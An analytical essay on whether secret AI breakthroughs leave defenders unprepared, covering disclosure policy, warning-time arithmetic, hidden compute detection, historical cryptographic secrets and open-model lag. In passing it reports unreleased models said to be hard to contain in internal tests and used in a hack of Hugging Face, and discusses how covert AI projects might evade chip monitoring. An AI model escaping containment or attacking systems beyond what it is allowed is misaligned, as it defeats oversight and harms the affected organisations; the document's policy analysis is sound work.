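# Secret breakthroughs in AI and the problem of preparing for them

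## The argument and the terms it uses

In December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) and two other federal agencies announced that American AI companies had told the government about discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances* reports that the companies did this privately, and nobody told the public what the discoveries were.

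The case raises the general question of whether keeping a large AI advance secret leaves the people who must defend against it worse off. Companies and governments withhold some AI research because attackers can copy published methods. If secrecy also leaves defenders unprepared, supporters of withholding research need to take that harm into account.

### The argument

The worry comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

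1. An actor can make a large advance in AI and hide it.
2. Defenders who know of an advance prepare better than defenders who do not.
3. Secrecy costs defenders more than it costs attackers.

Therefore, secrecy leaves defenders worse off.

Defenders here are the people or institutions that would have to act before the new capability does damage, such as the volunteers who maintain a software library, a bank's security staff, or a health ministry. The holder is the company or state that has the capability. Attackers are those who would use it to do harm, and they may include the holder.

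Premise 1 depends on facts about leaks, departing staff and rival researchers, and it may well hold for a few months but not for a decade. Premise 2 is less obvious than it sounds, because knowledge helps only defenders who can act on it. A hospital that learns of a new way into its network, but has no patch and no budget, gains little from knowing.

Premise 3 is the most disputed. A holder who says nothing about a breakthrough leaves both the bank's security staff and the criminal gang unaware of it. Which of them loses more depends on which would have acted faster, and that varies a great deal. A software company can sometimes ship a fix within days, but replacing the encryption across a whole government takes much longer. An executive order of June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish, as Matishak and Martin report in *Feds* (2026).

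The word "attackers" is also ambiguous. If the holder is the attacker, premise 3 is true almost by definition, because secrecy doesn't hinder someone who already has the method. But secrecy greatly hinders outsiders who would have to learn the method from the holder, so the premise could easily be false if they are the attackers. A reader can therefore accept the premise while picturing a rival state's hidden weapon, and then mistakenly apply the conclusion to a domestic laboratory deciding whether to publish a paper.

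### What the holder hides

Military and intelligence writers distinguish "clandestine" from "covert", which everyday English treats as synonyms. In a clandestine operation the sponsor hides the operation itself, while in a covert one it hides only its own part, and the effects may be plain to everyone. The US Air Force's F-117 stealth aircraft programme was clandestine because the Air Force flew the aircraft for years before acknowledging in 1988 that it existed. Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, was covert because security researchers had copies from 2010 but no government admitted to writing it.

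The argument is about clandestine advances, meaning capabilities that outsiders don't know exist. Defenders can at least analyze a covert attack, and the researchers who analyzed Stuxnet found flaws that Microsoft could then fix. A clandestine capability gives them no such starting point. The first large attack often ends the secrecy by showing everyone that the capability is possible. Codebreaking is an exception because decrypting intercepted messages leaves no trace on them, so the capability can stay clandestine through years of use.

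Every AI company has unreleased work that is a little better than its public work, so "breakthrough" needs a definition too. There is no sharp line between such work and a breakthrough, but a workable test for defence is whether a plan based on the public trend in AI capabilities would have failed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a trend fitted to data from METR, a research group that measures AI models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a skilled human. For closed models, which their developers do not offer for download, that length doubles about every 5.5 months. The trend suggests that models due out in half a year will handle tasks about twice as long as today's. Developers may already be testing those models in secret, but a defender who plans from the public trend has allowed for them. A hidden model that handled tasks eight times as long would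 be three doublings, or more than sixteen months, ahead, and the same defender's plan would be badly late.

A *clandestine breakthrough*, then, is a large gain in capability whose existence outsiders do not know of. That still leaves open which facts the holder is keeping back, and here the dispute turns on a further distinction:

- *Method secrecy* means withholding how to obtain a result. Outsiders may know perfectly well that the result exists.
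- *Capability secrecy* means withholding the fact that something can now be done.

The encryption announcement was mostly a case of method secrecy. Arab News reported in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* that Matthew Prince, who runs the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, confirmed that the company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. He added, "No, we can't give you all the details yet." Even in this case, method and capability were hard to separate, because a vague warning leaves people guessing at the size of the capability. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

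The reverse, a secret capability built with a public method, is less intuitive but quite possible in AI. A developer can apply a published method with far more data and computing power and not disclose the result. OpenAI described its 2019 language model GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of an earlier model described in a public paper. If the company had said nothing about GPT-2, the model's capability would have been secret even though the essentials of its method were public.

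*Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) similarly distinguishes technical information (papers, data, source code) from strategic information (goals, forecasts, timelines, who sits on an ethics board). The two divisions overlap but are not the same. Neither of Krakovna's lists includes what a model can do, although a laboratory's forecasts would reveal some of this. Krakovna also proposes that a developer could split the technical information further, publishing the code for the objective, which shows the system's goal, and withholding the code for the optimiser, which shows how the system pursues that goal.

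### Warning time and exposure

Premise 3 is easier to test when expressed as arithmetic. Let *L* be the date defenders learn of a capability, *A* the date an attacker can first use it, and *D* the time defenders need after *L* to complete a defence.

Warning time: *W* = *A* − *L*

Exposure: *E* = *D* − *W* if that is positive, and zero otherwise

Exposure is the period in which an attacker can use the capability and the defence is not yet in place. Surprise means that exposure is above zero because defenders learned of the capability too late. If they learn of it only from the attack, *W* is zero and exposure lasts for all of *D*.

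Suppose, with invented numbers, that the defence takes 12 months to prepare. Outside attackers will find the method themselves after 18 months (*independent rediscovery*), but if the holder publishes it, they can use it after 2 months. If the holder stays silent, defenders learn of the capability some other way after 10 months.

| What the holder does | Defenders learn | Attackers can use it | Warning time | Exposure |
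|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | month 10 | month 18 | 8 months | 4 months |
| Publishes the full method | month 0 | month 2 | 2 months | 10 months |
| Announces the capability, withholds the method | month 0 | month 18 | 18 months | none |

Compared with full publication, silence here delays defenders by 10 months and attackers by 16, so Premise 3 is false and defenders do better under secrecy. But if attackers would need 15 months to turn even a published method into a working attack, perhaps because they lack computing power, silence would delay them by only 3 months. Premise 3 would then be true, and publication would leave no exposure.

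After a capability is published, others still need time to reproduce it, and the argument depends partly on how long that takes. Krakovna argued in 2016 that papers and data are safer to share than code, because a neural network can be hard to reproduce from its paper when the results depend on fiddly settings and on the hardware. AI models can now write much of the missing code, so the delay is probably shorter than it was then.

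The favorable result in the last row of the table depends on two assumptions. The first is that the announcement does not help attackers. If learning that something is possible halved their search to 9 months, exposure would be 3 months, hardly better than with silence. The second is that defenders can work without knowing the method. Sometimes they can, by replacing an entire suspect system. If they need the details to know what to repair, *D* grows and the warning helps less.

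### Bostrom's kinds of openness

Method and capability are a coarse division. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), lists six things about which an AI developer can be open. An example of each:

- Source code. Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu had all released, by the time Bostrom wrote, software platforms on which anyone could build machine-learning systems.
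- Science. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, as an ordinary conference paper in 2017.
- Data. A Swiss public consortium trained a national language model and released its training data along with the model. This is rare: of sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined, none came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.
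- Safety techniques. Anthropic published its "constitutional AI" method in 2022, in which a model learns to criticise and revise its own answers against a written list of principles.
- Capabilities. Developers publish model cards, documents that set out how they built and tested a model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without one and added a six-page version three weeks later, according to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025).
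- Goals. OpenAI's charter of 2018 states what the company is trying to build and for whose benefit.

Source code, science and data count as method. When Bostrom writes "openness" without further comment, he means openness about code, algorithms and scientific ideas, so his general conclusions about openness are mostly about method. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is plausibly good, but that openness about code, science "and possibly capability" could tighten a race between developers. Because he is more hesitant about capability, his view leaves room for a policy of announcing capabilities while keeping methods secret.

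Bostrom also points out that being the first to know a technology has become feasible is worth money, because the holder can trade on that knowledge before market prices reflect it. Capability secrecy can therefore have a purely commercial motive, even when the company's method is safe from copying and the company isn't worried about attackers.

In Bostrom's account a developer can be open to different degrees on each of these dimensions. Calling a laboratory "open" or "secretive" is therefore of little use without specifying what it shares or withholds. Google was quick to claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro beat its competitors by "meaningful margins", but it was slow to publish the document that would have let outsiders examine the model. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their flagship models, yet *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave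 the three an average of only 30 points out of 100 for what they disclose.

### Hostile and friendly holders

The argument also tends to run together two quite different holders.

A *hostile holder*, such as a rival state, would use the capability or let others use it, and is not bound by other countries' publication rules. Arab News reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already storing other countries' encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later. If a foreign intelligence service doing this found a way to break the encryption, no disclosure law in Washington or London would make it reveal the discovery. Defenders can spy on the service, or they can prepare without waiting for news by moving early to *post-quantum cryptography*, which consists of encryption and signature schemes designed to resist quantum computers. Rival states clearly have a motive to attack. In the summer of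 2026 the NSA issued notices about a China-linked group attacking military targets and infrastructure and about a phishing campaign with Russian state support. Those notices concern hacking in general and are not evidence that either country has a hidden AI advance.

A *friendly holder*, such as a domestic company, does not want to attack anyone and could warn defenders. It may still keep quiet, to protect a commercial lead or for fear of helping criminals, but rules and agreements can influence what it does. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its model Mythos only to a few trusted organisations, because the model was so good at exposing weaknesses in software. This is *selective disclosure*, which means telling chosen defenders before, or instead of, the public. Governments can also restrict a friendly holder's releases, which they could not do to a laboratory run by a rival state. On 12 June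 the US government barred Anthropic from releasing Mythos to foreigners, and on 30 June it lifted the ban, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

The Mythos episode also shows that the reach of domestic law can work against defenders. For those eighteen days the order applied to foreigners in general, including defenders such as a foreign company wanting to check its own software. A duty to disclose is hard to enforce as well. Krakovna noted that outsiders can hardly verify how much technical information a company is sharing, so the duty depends partly on the company's honesty.

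"Friendly" describes a holder's relation to others, not its character. An American laboratory that Washington considers friendly is a potential hostile holder to Beijing. The label can also change without the holder's consent, since a thief who copies a friendly holder's model becomes a hostile holder of the same capability.

The remedy depends on who holds the breakthrough, because publication restrictions bind only friendly holders. They can slow a rival state's copying, but they give no warning of that state's own discoveries. When a domestic company holds the breakthrough, the restrictions directly affect what defenders learn about it. Evidence that rival states conceal breakthroughs therefore does little to settle what a domestic laboratory should publish.

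### How AI research moved towards withholding

When Bostrom wrote, the leading laboratories published most of their work. He said they did so because able young researchers wanted to publish, and a company that forbade it would have had trouble hiring them.

GPT-2 was an early and famous departure. In February 2019 OpenAI announced the model and published a paper and samples of its writing, but released only a small version, saying that people might use the full one to produce deceptive text at scale. Larger versions followed in stages, and the full model came out in November, when OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had publicized what GPT-2 could do while holding back the full model. Its 2023 report on GPT-4 went further. It gave detailed test results but left out the model's size, its training data and the computing power behind it, citing competition as well as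 safety.

By 2025, commercial motives were easier to see. Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, according to a Financial Times report quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). One researcher there said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Former researchers also said the company held back work in which Google's own models did poorly, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Outsiders could have learned from those results what the models could and couldn't do, which is a little different from learning how to build them. All of this comes from a single newspaper investigation, which drew on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions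 threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), so it is decent evidence about one laboratory.

The best measure for the industry as a whole is the index that Wan and colleagues compile, which scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The drop somewhat overstates the change in disclosure, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. The 2024 average was also higher partly because companies had to submit their own reports to take part that year. In 2025 the researchers had to gather the information themselves for six of the thirteen companies.

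The newcomers do not explain all of it. Meta lost 29 points between the two editions, Mistral lost 37 and OpenAI lost 14, while Google, Anthropic and Amazon lost less. AI21 Labs, one of the most open companies in the index, published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, and a change in scoring method cannot explain that omission.

Which topics companies disclose matters more to the argument than their average score. Wan and colleagues found that companies are most secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use the models after release. The same companies tend to report evaluations of capabilities and risks, though often without enough detail for others to repeat them. This is mostly method secrecy. The release decisions of 2026 look similar. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026) reports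 that in November OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model to vetted users. The public still knew that the model existed.

Capability secrecy is much harder to measure. The index was built to score flagship models that companies have already released, so it leaves out any *internal model*, meaning one that a developer uses or tests but has not released. Such models already do work relevant to defence. According to Arab News, Anthropic used unreleased versions of Claude to find the theoretical attack on encryption mathematics that it published within days of the government's warning. Outsiders learned what those models could do because the company decided to publish.

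## Whether a large advance in AI can be kept hidden

A developer can make a large advance in AI by using far more computing power or by having a better idea. The largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and use as much electricity as a small city. They are hard to hide, since builders, utilities, chip makers and satellite companies each see part of the project. An idea for a better training method is easier to keep secret because it may fit in a few pages of notes, and a dozen people can know it without anyone outside noticing.

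Most advances need both ideas and computing power. Eight people at Google described the transformer in a 2017 paper, but its full value appeared only after companies had spent billions of dollars on training. Outsiders can often see such spending without learning what it produced. Premise 1, that an actor can make a large advance and hide it, is therefore weakest for advances that need giant secret data centres. It is much stronger for ideas and for work inside publicly known data centres.

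### Internal models at AI companies

Every model exists for a while before the public can use it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. During those seven months, the company launched ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model. People around the world took ChatGPT for the state of the art, while OpenAI and a few partners knew that a stronger model existed.

A company can also use a model internally before releasing it. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, predicts in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) that the most advanced future systems will first be used inside the companies that build them. It called the governance of this internal use a "critical blind spot".

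METR, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), had made a similar complaint three months earlier. Many developers' safety policies centred on tests before public release. That works for products like cars, where the main danger is to the customer, but a test just before release comes late if the developer's own staff have been running the model for months. A California law now requires large developers to report some risks of internal use to the state, but the public still depends largely on what companies choose to disclose.

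Much of the most direct report on the present gap between unreleased and released models relies on unnamed sources. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models "far more powerful" than the ones they sell. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates spoke to her. They said that recent breakthroughs had shocked researchers, that the newest models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that some staff wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies permanently, while others wanted to stop training new ones.

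Two dozen is a lot of sources for a story like this, and people inside the companies are well placed to know. But the story doesn't attach a benchmark score or a number of months to "far more powerful". Many of the sources had also taken a side in the argument over release, and someone who wants training to stop has a reason to stress how strong the models are. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow the pace of releases. Anthropic's said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and mentioned that the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security. In the replies that Mills quotes, neither said how large the gap was.

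Better evidence comes from what the models have done in public. The Riemann hypothesis had been open for more than 150 years when, as Mills recounts, a mathematician at Anthropic presented a proof made with an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model. Unreleased models were also behind the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

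The public learned of the proofs because the companies wanted to show them, and of the hack because it had a victim. People would not have learned in either way about a capability that a company kept contained and didn't publicize. So these events show that a gap exists, but not how much of it remains hidden.

A forum debate in 2025 considered the extreme case of a secret *intelligence explosion*, a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, so that each advance speeds up the next. Those who thought it possible argued first that a company would have reasons to keep it secret. A company whose models speed up its own research has less need to sell the best ones. It may also fear theft by a foreign state, a scramble by competitors, or its own government stepping in to slow the work or take it over.

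The practical objections were that a company hiding such an advance would still need customers, investors, electricity and a large staff, any of which could give it away. The reply about staff was that a small group of people could direct thousands of AI systems doing most of the research, so fewer people would know enough to leak. The company could pay its bills by selling weaker models. Its data centres would look much the same from outside whether they were serving customers or running research. After years of inflated claims about AI, an employee who spoke up would have trouble being believed without documents or samples of the model's work.

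Sceptics doubted that AI would advance in a sudden jump. They expected cheap models to do much of what expensive ones can, which would make a lead less valuable. They also thought that if only one or two companies could make such a jump, governments would know which companies to watch. That helps officials, but does little for hospitals or software maintainers the officials don't inform.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things when they debated whether progress would jump, because progress can be smooth inside a company and still look abrupt from outside. If a developer releases a model every six months while its internal research speeds up, each release will be a bigger step than the last, even though its staff saw no sudden leap.

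### Hidden projects run by states

A state that wanted to hide a large AI project from everyone would have to hide the chips. Analysts count these in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip introduced in 2022, and 10,000 of them draw about 10 megawatts of power, all of which turns into heat. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, from the research institute Epoch AI, explains that large sites are discoverable mainly because of the massive chillers that remove this heat. Epoch AI tracks AI's growth, including in China, using satellite images, permits and hardware specifications. Its *AI data centers* page lists a November 2026 report on a Huawei site.

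*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates that the smallest undisguised facility outsiders could find would hold roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a building of its footprint. The main evidence is a program that sorts satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. At 1,000 H100-equivalents the cooling equipment resembles that of a hospital or hotel, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a shipping container.

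Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. Chip sales set a rough ceiling on the size of a hidden cluster. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and much of the rest could probably be traced with more work. That leaves something like a million chips that could be in a hidden cluster.

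These figures are uncertain. The 10,000 threshold rests on one analysis of open sources, as the two researchers acknowledge, and intelligence agencies may do better. Estimates of national totals also vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's supply at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 1.8 to 4.8 million. A hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be one-thirtieth the width of that range.

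A hidden site with 10,000 H100s would perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second if each chip ran at 40% of its peak speed. Of the treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four would forbid training runs above a fixed total, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The site would reach 10²⁵ operations in about a month but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ in under ten months.

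Neither could match the largest projects. When Epoch AI launched its data centre hub, it calculated that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of around 2.5 million H100s if the trend held. Splitting the chips among several sites would not obviously help hide them. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* argues that each site would still be too big to keep secret, though that article is from March 2025 and methods for training across distant sites have been improving.

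In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, released *AI 2040*, a scenario built around "Plan A", in which the US and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The group estimated how much computing power China could hold back without the US getting "unambiguous evidence of violation", if China began a competent effort one year before the agreement. A reader quotes the estimate under *Additional research for Plan A* as between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. The median was about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. A member of the team added that this figure did not yet account for detection, and that the team had "substantial uncertainty" about the whole model.

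Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) reports that the group behind the Plan A scenario expects to locate 98.5% of existing chips. By the group's calculation, a hidden military project running on the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. The article isn't an outside check, because its author wrote some of the scenario's text. In the scenario, the hidden project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with around 200 million.

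The AI Futures Project estimates a less than 10% chance that a covert project would both stay undetected and advance fast enough to win. The chance of staying undetected could be much higher on its own. For example, if a project had a 50% chance of escaping detection and then a 15% chance of advancing fast enough, its chance of doing both would be 7.5%. One critic pointed out that a state could gain from cheating without winning, because the agreement had slowed its rival.

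The figure of "more than a decade" depends on how much computing power and how many ideas reach the hidden project during those years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in which both countries stop at a fixed level of AI while computing power keeps growing. That growth lets a secret project catch up to the frozen level faster later in the pause than at its start, even if it begins equally far behind.

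All of these estimates assume a treaty under which inspectors monitor declared data centres, so a cheat would have to use undeclared ones and hide them. No such treaty is in force, so a state can train a secret model in a publicly known data centre. Satellite images of the chillers would show that the computers were running, but not what they were being used for. Epoch AI says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that even with a perfect analysis of a site, outsiders may not know who uses it or how much. The published odds of detection therefore overstate the chance of detecting a secret model today.

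Outsiders need records or people to learn what happens inside a known site. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of a company whose claim to have spent a billion dollars' worth of computing on weather simulations should make an inspector suspicious. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists spies, whistleblowers, accidental leaks and formal interviews, and rates these human sources as highly feasible within a year. Only spies and leaks are much use against a state that has not entered into any agreement.

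A treaty that limits chips would also miss a large enough advance in algorithms. In the discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, one reader expected researchers to find a learning method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make counting chips useless. Another replied that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on scale, so small groups are unlikely to find such a method. Nobody in the exchange had a way to settle the question. Even a smaller advance is a problem, because a method that gets ten times as much out of each chip lets a site with 10,000 chips do the work of 100,000. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) addresses the harder problem of checking research itself and lists 28 mechanisms for doing so, including some aimed at covert projects.

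### Two ideas that stayed secret

In two well-documented cases, governments kept important ideas in cryptography secret for years. Both cases involved mathematics, so there was no large facility to hide.

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which usually meant sending it by courier. In January 1970 James Ellis, at the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, wrote an internal paper arguing that this was unnecessary, because the recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep another private for unlocking them. Ellis had shown that this was possible but had no practical method. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had recently joined the agency, found one based on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large primes. In 1974 his colleague Malcolm Williamson devised a related way for two people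 to agree on a key over an open line.

GCHQ told the NSA and published nothing. It made little use of the discovery because the calculations were too slow for the equipment of the day. A few Americans were independently working on the same problem. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, had a partial solution in 1974. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the general idea and a method of key exchange in November 1976. In August 1977, *Scientific American* described the factoring-based system of Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, which is essentially the same as Cocks's. GCHQ acknowledged its work only in December 1997, a month after Ellis died.

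The second idea was *differential cryptanalysis*, a way of attacking ciphers. An attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then studies how the differences pass through the cipher to work out the key. Researchers at IBM discovered the technique in 1974 while designing the cipher that became the US Data Encryption Standard (DES), and found that the NSA already knew of it. IBM strengthened the cipher's internal tables against the attack and kept the reason secret at the NSA's request. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, working in Israel, presented the same technique at a conference in August 1990. Don Coppersmith, one of the IBM designers, confirmed the earlier discovery in print in 1994.

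| Secret idea | Held from | Outsiders published it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle of public-key encryption (Ellis) | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| Factoring method (Cocks) | November 1973 | August 1977 | 3 years 9 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM) | 1974 | August 1990 | about 16 years |

In each row, the lead ended because others independently rediscovered the work, not because of a spy, defector or journalist. The official disclosures came years later and changed only the historical record. GCHQ kept its secret for almost 28 years, but its lead lasted only until 1976 or 1977.

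The DES case also shows that a secret can stay hidden even when evidence of it is public. The government published the cipher, including its tables, in 1975. Outsiders could see that someone had chosen the tables with care, and some suspected a hidden weakness. Biham and Shamir instead found that DES resisted their new attack unusually well, and that small changes to the tables made it much weaker. Designers elsewhere had missed the clue, and FEAL, a cipher that Japan's telephone company published in 1987, was very easy to break with the same attack.

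### Leaks, staff and rediscovery

The main objection to premise 1 is that a lead in AI would last far less than sixteen years. In the early 1970s, few people outside government worked seriously on cryptography. AI now has tens of thousands of researchers, several rich companies pursuing the same results, and staff who move between them.

An idea is likely to be found sooner when more groups are looking for it. In a simple model, *N* groups work independently, and each has the same small chance *p* of finding the idea in any month. The average wait until one of them succeeds is then about 1/(*Np*) months. An idea that would take one group ten years on average would take twenty groups six months.

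Real groups aren't independent. They read the same papers and get faster chips at about the same time, so an idea tends to come within reach of all of them together. The second discovery may therefore follow the first sooner than the model implies. But the groups can also share a blind spot. If they are all making the current type of AI model bigger, they could miss a better type for years, as academics missed differential cryptanalysis.

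Secrecy also affects the rate. Nearly all the public evidence about fast rediscovery in AI comes from a time when laboratories published their building blocks. If more of them adopt embargoes like the one at Google DeepMind, each group will have fewer of the others' results to work from, and *p* will fall. Any laboratory that pulled ahead would then keep its lead for longer.

Leaks are frequent, but they usually reveal too little to support the objection. In November 2023 Reuters reported that OpenAI staff had warned their board about a project called Q*, which could solve school-level mathematics problems. In July 2024 Reuters reported that the project was now called Strawberry and was about reasoning. OpenAI released the result, o1-preview, that September. During those ten months, anyone who read the news could know that OpenAI had something new in reasoning but not how good it was, and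 many dismissed the reports as hype. Mills's sources have similarly told the public that there is a gap for the current generation of models, but have given no way to measure it.

Information also spreads when staff change jobs. A researcher who joins a competitor can't legally bring the code, but will remember which approaches worked and which failed. This mostly helps rival developers. The people who maintain a hospital's network don't hire from AI laboratories, so an advance that competitors know about can still surprise the people who will have to defend against it.

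The historical record isn't enough to determine how long secret leads last on average. Historians know of the two cryptographic cases because someone rediscovered the ideas and the original holders later disclosed their work. Secrets that no one has rediscovered are missing from the record, and leads that ended after a few weeks are too unremarkable to be remembered. The two cases prove that a lead of several years is possible in a small field, but not that one is likely in AI.

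### What the open-weight lag measures

The closest thing to a modern measurement is the lag between closed models and *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into a single score. The average gap is 8 points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

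The estimated lag of open models depends on what the tests cover. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months and listed GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the leading open model. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers have not seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Correcting a four-month estimate by that factor would raise it to nearly eight months.

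It is tempting to read these numbers as the longest that anyone can stay ahead. They measure something else. The lag runs from one public release to another, and a hidden lead begins when the holder first has the capability. Let *h* be the time the first developer held its model before release, *g* the published lag between the two releases, and *f* the time the follower held its own model before release. The real interval between the two developers' having the capability is then

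*h* + *g* − *f*

For GPT-4, *h* was seven months. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, took more than a year to replicate GPT-4's capability. Meta released that model in July 2024, so *g* was sixteen months. The interval was therefore 23 months, minus however long Meta had been testing its model. The lag was much shorter for reasoning models. DeepSeek's R1 followed o1-preview by four months, but OpenAI had been working on the project for at least ten months before it released anything.

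R1's developers also had the advantage of following a public release. Once a model is on sale, competitors know that such a model can be built, and they can question it, study its answers and sometimes train their own models on those answers. R1's developers could see that longer reasoning improved results before they had matched them. Developers trying to rediscover an unannounced capability would lack this help and might take much longer than four months, and others might not be looking for it at all.

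Matching an old score is also different from reaching the frontier. According to June figures in *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, the same as a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, had reached 60. The 3.4-month gap was therefore the time an open model took to match an older closed model, and nobody yet knew when one would reach 60.

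The gap between the leader's model and the best open-weight models can overstate the leader's lead, because the developers of open-weight models are not usually its closest competitors. Another closed laboratory may be only weeks behind and may already have the same unreleased capability. In that case the leader has almost no lead over that laboratory, even though the public and most defenders don't know that either of them has the capability.

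### Whether a few months is enough

Suppose an AI company can hide an advance for about six months. In the public trend, the length of task that models can complete doubles every 5.5 months. If the company's internal models have only kept pace with that trend, a defender who plans from it has already allowed for them, and the advance is not a breakthrough.

The result changes if progress inside the company speeds up. Let internal progress run at *k* times the public pace during *h* hidden months. A defender who has allowed for the usual delay will then be wrong by

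*h*(*k* − 1) / 5.5 doublings

If *h* is six months and *k* is 3, the error is about 2.2 doublings, so the hidden model would handle tasks more than four times as long as the defender had planned for. If *k* is 1, the error is zero however long the company waits, provided that the defender knows how long that is. Defenders therefore learn little from the length of the lead unless they also know the pace of the hidden research, which they can't see. Mills's sources describe breakthroughs that shocked researchers, which suggests that *k* is above 1, but they gave no figures, so it would be rash to base a defence budget on their accounts.

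A lead also has to last long enough for its holder to use it. Ellis and his colleagues were years ahead of the rest of the world but got little from it, because the equipment of the 1970s couldn't run their method at a useful speed. A state with a four-month lead in designing a weapon would probably lose that lead before it finished the factory. But four months is far more than enough for someone with a new way into widely used software, who can break into thousands of networks within days.

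## How much warning defenders need

Premise 2 is that defenders prepare better when they know of an advance. How much the knowledge helps depends on how long the defence takes. A month's notice helps a company that can ship a software patch in three weeks a great deal, but it does almost nothing for a navy that needs ten years to change its submarines.

### A worked illustration

The earlier formula for exposure amounts to the larger of zero and *L* + *D* − *A*, where *L* is the date defenders learn of the capability, *D* is the time they need to respond, and *A* is the date attackers can first use it.

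The numbers below are invented and only illustrate how the three quantities interact. A company discovers a new kind of attack at month 0, and outside attackers would find the same method on their own at month 12. One group of defenders can fix its systems in 6 months, but another has to replace them, which takes 48 months.

| What the company does | Defenders learn | Attackers can use it | Exposure, 6-month defence | Exposure, 48-month defence |
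|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing, so defenders learn from the first attack | month 12 | month 12 | 6 months | 48 months |
| Tells defenders alone | month 2 | month 12 | none | 38 months |
| Publishes the method, which attackers then copy | month 2 | month 5 | 3 months | 45 months |

A private warning lets the fast defenders finish four months early. The slow defenders gain more time, ten months, but attackers still have more than three years to hurt them.

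Publication shortens exposure by 3 months in both columns, because attackers need 3 months to copy the method. It is better than silence here only because the attackers would have found the method anyway. If they would never have found it, secrecy is far better, because it leaves no exposure, while publication creates 3 months of it for one group and 45 for the other. Even a private warning would gain nothing in that case, and defenders would pay for a defence they didn't need.

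A company deciding whether to publish doesn't know which case it is in. Let *p* be the chance that attackers would find the method on their own at month 12, and assume that otherwise they never would. Silence then gives an expected exposure of *pD* months and publication gives *D* − 3, so publication is better only if

*p* > 1 − 3/*D*

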